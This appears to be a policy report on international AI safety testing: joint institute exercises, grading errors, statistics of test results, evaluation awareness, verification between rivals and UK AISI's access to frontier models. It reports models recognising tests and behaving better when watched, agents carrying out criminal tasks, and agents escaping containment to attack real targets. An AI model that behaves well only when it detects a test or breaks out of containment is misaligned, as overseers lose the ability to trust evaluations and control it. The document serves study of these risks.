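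Agents had more ways to fail than chatbots. A chatbot can pass by declining to explain a crime, but an agent works through several steps, and the graders failed it if it carried out even part of a harmful task. An agent could also fail without doing any harm, for example by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down while the agent was carrying them out. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean the agent did something dangerous in the other 54% of tasks.

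The two exercises also used different models, harms, languages and numbers of tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The institutes adapted some of the agents' tasks from chatbot tests, changing questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions such as "do this for me". They could have isolated the effect of letting a model act by giving the same model both versions and counting only whether it helped with the harm.

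Part of the drop is probably real, because the agents did carry out some plainly criminal tasks. One made up an identity and used it in a simulated application for an American Social Security number. But the published figures can't show how much less safe a model becomes when it has tools.

### How the set-up changes a score

Singapore's low maths score in the pilot came from how the test was run, not from the model's ability, and an institute working alone might have published it. When the three teams shared their code and transcripts, they found that they had extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A correct solution counts as wrong if the limit cuts it off before the last line, or if the scoring program looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9%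 to 96.2%.

The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British team gave it basic instructions. Both results can be right, since the British test measured what the model does with little help and the American test measured what it can do with more. For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because an attacker would also work on improving the instructions.

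In the agent exercise's hacking strand, the choice of test had the biggest effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI cautions that more capable models might make better use of it. One model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. Seah and colleagues identify the model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise names Model F.

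The models also ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such a fault can make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

Translation can change what a test measures. Canadian testers wrote their Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to be malicious no longer were. Agents were harder to test because the institutes also had to translate parts of the software. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working, and the agent's score could fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

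Grading was a bigger problem. Evaluators often use one model to judge another because people can't read every answer in a large test. In the language exercise, the judge model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on about 18.9% in Japanese. The judge model often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The judge model accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

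The judges did worse at grading agents, disagreeing with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. One task was to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed it as harmless. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

These errors can change a result substantially. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 72 of 156 tasks (46%), and a judge model grades 36 of the tasks (23%) differently. If all 36 are failures that the judge model marked as passes, the agent's score rises to 108 passes (69%).

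Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute without speakers of these languages might never have noticed it. This is the best evidence so far that joint testing finds errors a single country would miss.

### The Network's guidance

In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) turned some of these lessons into its first best-practice document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark.

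Evaluators should distinguish between how they get an answer and how they score it. They should always score answers in the same way, but they can prompt models differently when they want to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak.

Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another set they have not looked at. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the first set and overstate what the model can do. The document suggests keeping back 20% to 30% of the questions for the reported score. Evaluators should also check any judge model against human grades, keep complete logs from both the tested model and the judge, and record which company ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services.

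The document recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible. A model may see public ones in training or find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a public test and obtained the answers.

The document doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards, tendencies or human uplift, or explain how to interpret results. These omissions are serious because most of the evidence on extreme risks comes from such tests. UK AISI's Zero Energy range tests agents, its sabotage study measures tendencies, and the Boston laboratory trial measured uplift. The document refers agent testers to other guidance, and UK AISI says the Network will pay particular attention to agents next.

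It also leaves three questions open:

- How can evaluators measure whether a model has recognised a test if the model doesn't mention it?
- Are cheaper versions of a test, which use less computing power, good practice?
- What should evaluators with little money or time do first?

France's institute has suggested an answer to the last of these. It advises evaluators to start with the decision the test will inform, run a quick test, and go deeper only if the result could change the decision.

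In February, members had listed other disagreements in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, or how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a safeguard. That seems sensible, but it will make the most important tests the hardest for outsiders to repeat.

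### What a perfect score proves

If an institute gives a model 300 requests and it never does anything dangerous, the model might still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The institute can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 requests, the limit is about 1%.

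With 300 trials, the institute can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. Five institutes with 300 trials each have 1,500 in total and can rule out rates above about 0.2%. By the same rule, if an agent had passed all 156 tasks in one language of the agent exercise, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still have been almost 2%.

The gain from joint testing depends on the institutes sending different requests. Suppose a model always fails on one type of request, which makes up 1% of all requests, and never fails otherwise. An institute that picks 300 requests at random has about a 5% chance of missing that type (0.99³⁰⁰). If four more institutes send the same 300 requests, the chance is still 5%. If each picks its own 300 at random, the chance that all five miss it falls to about one in 3.5 million (0.99¹⁵⁰⁰).

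Repeating a prompt can be useful, because a model may pass once and fail the next time. In one set of 79 hacking challenges from the agent exercise, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. The correlation between repeats, ρ, is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new prompt and 1 if it always gives the same result. When five institutes run the same 300 prompts, their 1,500 trials give about as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones, or 500 if ρ is 0.5.

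A model that behaves differently when tested weakens the result more. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 trials then provide evidence about real use. For each case, the table shows the highest failure rate in real use that the institutes could not rule out if they saw no failures.

| Situation | Trials that count | Highest rate not ruled out |
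|---|---|---|
| One institute, 300 prompts | 300 | 1% |
| Five institutes, 1,500 different prompts | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Five institutes, the same 300 prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Five institutes, the same 300 prompts, ρ = 1 | 300 | 1% |
| Five institutes, 1,500 different prompts, model recognises 90% of tests | 150 | 2% |
| Five institutes, 1,500 different prompts, model recognises every test | 0 | 100% |

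If the model recognises every test, a million more trials would not help. The institutes usually won't know which row of the table applies, because they can't be sure how many tests the model recognised.

Even in the best case, a test can only put an upper limit on the average failure rate for requests like those it included. A failure rate of 0.2% is more reassuring about accidents than about misuse, because attackers can keep trying.

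### Models that recognise tests

Researchers have good evidence that many models can distinguish tests from real use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represent the two differently internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognizing a test as several abilities, so a model may do badly on one measure and well on another.

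Chinese models can also recognize safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

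When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a pass is less valuable only if that recognition changes what the model does. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%. The earlier research was all in English, according to the paper, so joint testing could add evidence from other languages.

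More recent models give more cause for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told the task was part of a test. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger spent a few days on the experiment, which used a single task, and calls it very tentative. Still, a tester who relied on the 7% figure would have underestimated Fable 5.2's usual rate by a factor of about five.

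Anthropic has measured test recognition on a larger scale. In 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model suggested that recognising a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for three other recent models was 32% to 36%. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company says little or nothing about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

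Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is under observation, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Both are possible in the joint exercises. In July 2025, some agents carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing such things in the real world.

When a model can recognise that it is being tested, tests of what it can do are more reliable than tests of how it tends to behave, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. If it fails, it may have held back. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

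Evaluators can reduce the problem by making their tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared three measures of test recognition in GPT-5.2. The rates were much higher in traditional tests than in real use, but in simulated use they were within 2.6 times the real rates. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during its ordinary work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for Beam and found similar rates, except in its jailbreak test. Neither method is conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

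### What more countries can fix

Adding more countries to joint testing helps most to catch mistakes that differ from one institute to another. Other teams can find a faulty scoring program, as they did in the pilot, and native speakers can correct a judge model that misreads Telugu.

Joint testing can also raise the chance that a team draws out a dangerous ability. If five teams worked independently and each had a 30% chance of finding the instructions that reveal it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 30% is illustrative, but the pilot's reading scores show how much difference one team's extra effort can make.

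The exercises got less of this benefit than they could have because the lead institutes did most of the model runs. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the agent exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya did write ten new fraud tasks, which is useful because extra trials are worth running when they include new tasks.

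By February 2025 the institutes had agreed on one software tool and one way of prompting for the hacking tests, which saved time when they reviewed the results. The rule in the best-practice document suggests that members can still save this time, without sharing every blind spot, if they score answers in the same way but write many of their own prompts.

Involving more countries does little to address the problem that models can detect when they are being tested. If ten institutes use tests that all look artificial, they could all get misleadingly reassuring results from the same model. The most promising remedies depend on comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and developers hold the records of real use. One institute able to make that comparison would probably learn more about this problem than nine institutes running public tests.

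Joint testing could help testers estimate how many dangers they have all missed, which no single tester can do alone. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two institutes search the same model separately, and one finds 20 serious flaws and the other 15. If 10 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The institutes have found 25 of them, so about 5 remain. If only 3 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and about 68 remain.

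The institutes would have to search independently, which is another reason not to share every prompt. The estimate would tend to be too low because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. It would also leave out flaws that appear only in real use.

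## Which safety research rivals can share

The joint exercises did not include China, whose companies build most of the leading models outside the United States. Safety research can reach every frontier developer only if rivals share some of it, but a government may fear that sharing would help the other side build more dangerous systems.

Scientists already cross this divide routinely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook the UK as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have done far less together. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the danger of cooperation depends on the kind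 of research, and they describe four ways it could backfire:

- **It could advance AI everywhere.** A method meant to make models safer may also make them more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
- **It could help a rival catch up.** The leading country might explain a technique that its own companies already use, and the rival would then close part of the gap.
- **It could expose other secrets.** Researchers who want to know whether a model could shut down a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
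- **It could give someone a chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides wrote, or use shared computers for something else.

### Comparing four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues assess how these risks apply to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols here are written procedures and definitions, and infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use. The table sets out their analysis and adds some points about who would gain.

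| Area | What rivals would share | Who gains | What could leak | How to limit the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about chips, training runs and audits | Any country that wants an agreement it can check | Details of chips and data-centre security; a backdoor could let one side fake compliance | Use devices that work with any chip; publish designs and pay people to find flaws |
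| Protocols | Definitions of incidents, safety frameworks, standards for protecting weights | Regulators everywhere, and developers with weak procedures | Little, unless the text covers national security in detail | Write down only what all sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a shared computing cluster | Researchers who can't afford their own | Details of national computer systems; computing power for harmful work | Share general-purpose testing tools; monitor how people use a cluster |
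| Evaluations | Test questions, scoring methods, ways to draw out a model's full ability | Testers, especially those working in several languages | Knowledge about weapons; techniques that improve a rival's models | Work on harmless subjects and on the reliability of tests |

They rate protocols "minimal" on all four risks. They rate verification minimal on the two risks that involve AI capabilities, and between minimal and moderate on the other two. Infrastructure and evaluations each get at least one "moderate". Verification is favoured because it mostly confirms a claim that somebody has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. Protocols are favoured because they put common knowledge into an agreed form.

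These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and are not based on experiments. A Chinese official might well rate verification as riskier if it relied on security features inside American chips. The paper also does not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, in which case their value depends on whether everyone follows them. Protocols can also be abused. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese companies pushed through to their own advantage, though they consider this an exception.

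### An incident form and a biology test

A common format for incident reports is one of the safest things rivals could share. For the Hugging Face breach, a report in that format might have recorded what the agents did, when staff noticed, how staff stopped them, and whether the same method might work elsewhere.

A Chinese developer reading that report would learn that OpenAI had an agent capable of such an attack, but nothing about how to train one, so both capability risks are small. The method of escape is more sensitive because it may depend on an unfixed software flaw. The form could therefore have two parts: a short warning within a day or so, and a technical account once engineers had fixed the flaw. The victim's name could wait for the second part, since an attacker might otherwise target a company that was still recovering.

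A blank incident report form contains no secrets, so two governments could agree on one and practise with an invented accident before exchanging real reports. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, one country might report every unauthorised login and the other only cases that caused damage, and after identical years the first could report 50 incidents and the second two. Existing public databases rely on news articles, according to Bucknall and colleagues, so they miss accidents known only inside companies.

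The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Until more countries have such arrangements, there would be little information to share in an international format.

A test set for biological capability is much harder to share. Suppose American specialists write 300 questions on the steps where people trying to make a dangerous pathogen most often fail. A rival's experts would learn from the questions which steps the Americans consider decisive, and the answers would help with those steps. A developer could also train on the questions, or use the score to guide a model towards the ability the test was meant to detect.

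The instructions that testers use are also sensitive because they can improve commercial products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which once produced large improvements on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their products. If the two countries tested a model together, the rival's staff might also get access to a version without safeguards.

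The rivals could still share the test's design while each wrote its own questions and kept them secret. They could agree on how many novices a trial needs, what the comparison group may use, and how to score the results. To find out whether their tests measured the same thing, each could run its own on the same ten open-weight models and exchange only the rankings. Each side would already have its own ranking, so it would learn little about weapons from the other's. If the rankings were similar, a later warning that some model had crossed a threshold would be easier to believe.

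A more ambitious answer is a sealed computer system in which the tester can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by Chinese, Western and other scientists, describes such double-blind testing as possible in principle but says it would need a lot of engineering. The scores would still leak some information, which a developer that could submit a new version every day could use to improve its model. The system would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and perhaps report only whether the model passed.

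### What a country would have to prove

Verification is the other area Bucknall and colleagues favour, and it is far less developed than the incident form. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a country has to show both that the AI work it declares follows the rules and that it isn't doing other AI work in secret.

Take a rule that developers must test any very large model for help with weapons before they release it widely. To show that it had obeyed, a developer and its government would have to prove five things:

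1. The declared code, data and chips really produced this model.
2. The model got the test results that the developer reported.
3. The model now serving customers is the one that took the test.
4. The other chips in the developer's known data centres weren't training something else.
5. No large data centre is missing from the declaration.

To let an inspector check its account of a training run, a developer could save copies of the model at regular points during training. The inspector would pick some stretches between copies at random and repeat them on trusted computers. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it had falsified only one stretch in a thousand, the same check would catch it about 6% of the time. Researchers also have to deal with small numerical differences between honest repetitions, and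 with code designed to fool the check.

The third is similar. At the time of the test, the developer would record a hash of the weights, a short string of characters calculated from them. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. Inspectors could later sample the answers customers received and check whether the tested model produces them.

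For the fourth, inspectors would compare the declared work with what the chips appear to have done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would have to show, on request, that its declared work matches the record. Power use gives a rougher check. If meters in a data centre with 10,000 chips are off by up to 5%, 500 chips could do secret work all year undetected. That is too few to train a frontier model quickly, but enough to remove the safeguards from an existing one.

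These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it helps to show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Which chips are there and whether the records look right | Usable now, but takes a lot of staff |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects or false records | Usable now; success depends on how loyal the people involved are |
| Intelligence and satellite images | Undeclared sites | In use; poor at finding small sites |
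| Power and current sensors | Whether the chips' total work adds up | Research |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared work | Research |
| Security features inside chips | What code a chip ran | Some are common, but a determined state could probably get around them |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) comes to the same judgement about inspections and adds that they can't provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access can often make up for missing technology. Two countries could therefore start before the sensors are ready if they were willing to let each other's inspectors in. That is a large concession, and the technical methods are attractive mainly because they would reduce it.

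Research on the sensors is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including while it trains a model in short bursts hidden among ordinary work for customers. A data centre, by contrast, has thousands of chips, and its owner may want to deceive the inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on export controls, where an auditor can already direct staff around a data centre by video to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be.

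The fifth proof may be the hardest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first as dangerous models came to need less computing power. It cites Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located only 15% of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with spies and inspectors would find more.

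Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running for 90 days at 40% efficiency, 10,000 of them would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk. A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore train a model above that threshold, though probably not one at the frontier of 2026.

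### What the United States and the Soviet Union shared

Rivals have shared safety technology under worse conditions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This was in America's own interest, because a Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rogue officer would probably have been aimed at the United States. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it also helped that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

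The United States and the Soviet Union later worked together on verification. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. Both governments saw the method work on a real explosion without handing over the design of a bomb. The treaty took effect two years later.

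AI researchers could copy this experiment fairly closely. An American and a Chinese company could each train a small, harmless model in a data centre that the other had fitted with sensors, and both could try to cheat. They would find out which monitoring methods worked before any agreement depended on them.

The lock is a less exact precedent because it doesn't change a nuclear weapon's explosive power, whereas the methods that keep an AI model under control often also help it work well. Political trust can also break down. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

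### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists have been looking for common ground on AI since October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Venice in 2024, the participants called AI safety a "global public good". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likened that meeting to the Cold War conferences at which scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with misalignment.

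The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in full, is more practical. Its signatories want leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks across borders and to coordinate mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. But they ask each of these countries to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological capability. They also want research on biological defences to avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product.

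This is close to the division that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, in which rivals share common procedures but keep dangerous tests to themselves. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because many of the same people are involved in the paper and the dialogues. The paper's two lead authors work at the organisations that host the dialogues, and Bengio contributed to both. But Yao and Zhang are senior figures in Chinese AI, and their signatures show that the idea has support in China too.

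A larger group has been meeting in Singapore. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed research priorities there, and their conclusions were published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). People from 13 countries took part in the May 2026 meeting. Contributors to the 2026 edition include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, the contributors use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, and compare it to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. Their examples include risk thresholds, some verification methods, and shared reports of serious incidents.

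The new edition also gives much more weight to resilience, because a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone isn't enough. It acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers lacked a reason to use the research that was already available.

Chinese institutions have led other joint work in 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report with Zeng Yi and Qiao Qian, two researchers in Beijing, but its drafters all worked at Chinese institutions or for the conference. The report recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations, verification and incident response, and help one another build the skills for them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also led the conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), and Beijing Normal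 University reported that they chaired the launch of an international research network on AI governance.

None of these texts obliges a government or a company to do any of the research. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that their governments had held none since May 2024. The governments have since announced a channel for incidents. In a Chinese version of the article, published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao proposes starting with misuse. The two countries could name the kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. Xiao thinks politics is now a bigger obstacle than technology, and wants both sides to avoid new sanctions just before they talk. If politics is the bigger obstacle, choosing carefully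 what to share will achieve little until relations improve.

### Safety research that makes models more useful

Sceptics can object that the line between safety and capability is too blurred for rivals to share only safety research. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and it made models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted to use.

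The Singapore scientists write that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents, and that progress on both is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean this as encouragement, but it also gives the sceptics another argument, because a government that fears its rival's army or intelligence service may not want to help it get reliable agents.

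Safer models could lead to more accidents if they are used more. If a shared technique halved the chance that a rival's agents would do something dangerous on each task, but the rival then used them for three times as many tasks, the expected number of dangerous actions would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

This is a good argument against sharing some research, but a weak one against sharing an incident form, which nobody can use to improve a model, or most work on verification. It also applies to techniques like learning from human feedback only if a government can keep them from its rival. American and British researchers published the early work on that technique openly, and Chinese companies now use it too, so refusing to cooperate officially would have made almost no difference.

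Supporters can also point to what the first country gets in return, as with the nuclear locks. Suppose a rival's agents have a 4% chance of causing an accident that would do 500 units of harm to the first country, and a shared method would halve that chance after allowing for any extra use of the agents. Sharing the method would reduce the first country's expected harm by 10 units (0.02 × 500), so it should share only if helping its rival would do it less than 10 units of harm. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows why the answer can differ from one method to the next.

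A rough way to sort the research is to ask whether a rival with no interest in safety would still want it. It would have no use for a definition of an AI incident, but it would want better ways to draw out a model's full ability or make agents finish long tasks reliably. Methods for monitoring agents are harder to classify, because they can catch an agent breaking out of a test but can also give a military commander enough confidence to use agents in a war.

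## Who gets access to models, and who acts on the results

Two governments can agree on a test but lack access to a model to run it on. Companies decide who sees their models before release, although their home governments can sometimes overrule them. A bad result also changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testers, had trouble getting access in September 2026.

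### How the UK lost early access to a model

UK AISI tests models before release because companies let it, and the arrangement had worked well for years. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models together. They jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year, and in July 2026 they published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

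Anthropic then released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, was for vetted users only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, names METR as an outside tester. The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

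A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. Much of the story relies on anonymous sources. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) sets out who said what in September, and later reports cover the reversal.

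| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement | On record |
| The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 | Its director, Henry de Zoete | On record |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Politico; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg | Unnamed official |
| The US wanted to secure its own systems first | A senior US official, to Politico | Unnamed official |
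| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico, which wrote that the company appeared to have agreed | Unconfirmed; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The US dropped the request | The Telegraph, on 11 October | A British minister confirmed the next day that testing would continue |

The request may not fully explain Anthropic's decision. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible", which suggests that the government had a say in the decision. But earlier in the year the US had barred the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic may have been following that restriction. By 9 September, Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds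 Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

The stated reason is serious, because a government needs time to repair its own systems before others learn of their flaws. The US official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier tests of Anthropic's models, unless the US tested each model first and still left the British enough time for their own tests.

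The length of the American review therefore matters more than who goes first. Suppose each government needs three weeks and the company plans to launch in four. If the British start only after the Americans finish, they get one week, but if both governments test at the same time, both finish before the launch.

A developer might also have been cautious because AISI's own agents attacked real targets in July, after which the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reviewed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its work. For most of September, it could not have run its riskiest tests on Mythos 5.1 even with full access. Officials didn't mention the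 incident in the reasons they gave, but a company that gives others access to a model without safeguards has good reason to ask how they will contain it.

The British government won the argument fairly quickly. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models, and that the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the Telegraph's report (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

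Access seems to have resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card that includes a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card came out the same day as the model, so the institute almost certainly had access before the release. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. But the paper appeared two weeks after the model's launch, so some or all of the tests could have been run after the launch.

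### What each level of access shows

After losing early access, the institute could still have used Fable 5.1 as any customer could. But Anthropic puts safeguards on the public version, so the institute would have learned much less about what the underlying model can do.

| Level of access | What the tester can conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released product behaves with its safeguards on | Ability behind the safeguards; problems the developer could have fixed before release |
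| Early access to the protected version | Whether the safeguards have gaps, while there is still time to close them | Ability behind the safeguards; later changes to the model |
| Early access with safeguards off | What a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do | Why the model acts as it does |
| The model's reasoning text | Whether it mentions a test or plans to deceive | Anything it doesn't write down |
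| The model's internal workings | Whether signals inside it point to something its text leaves out | How staff use and supervise the model |
| Staff-like presence in the company | Whether monitoring, security and internal use match what the company says | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |

Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks and its filters block 95% of attempts, whatever the task. A tester with a public account would see it succeed 4% of the time (0.80 × 0.05). A weak model with no filters could get the same score. The two models pose very different risks, since one successful jailbreak would expose the first model's full ability. A tester can only tell them apart with the filters switched off.

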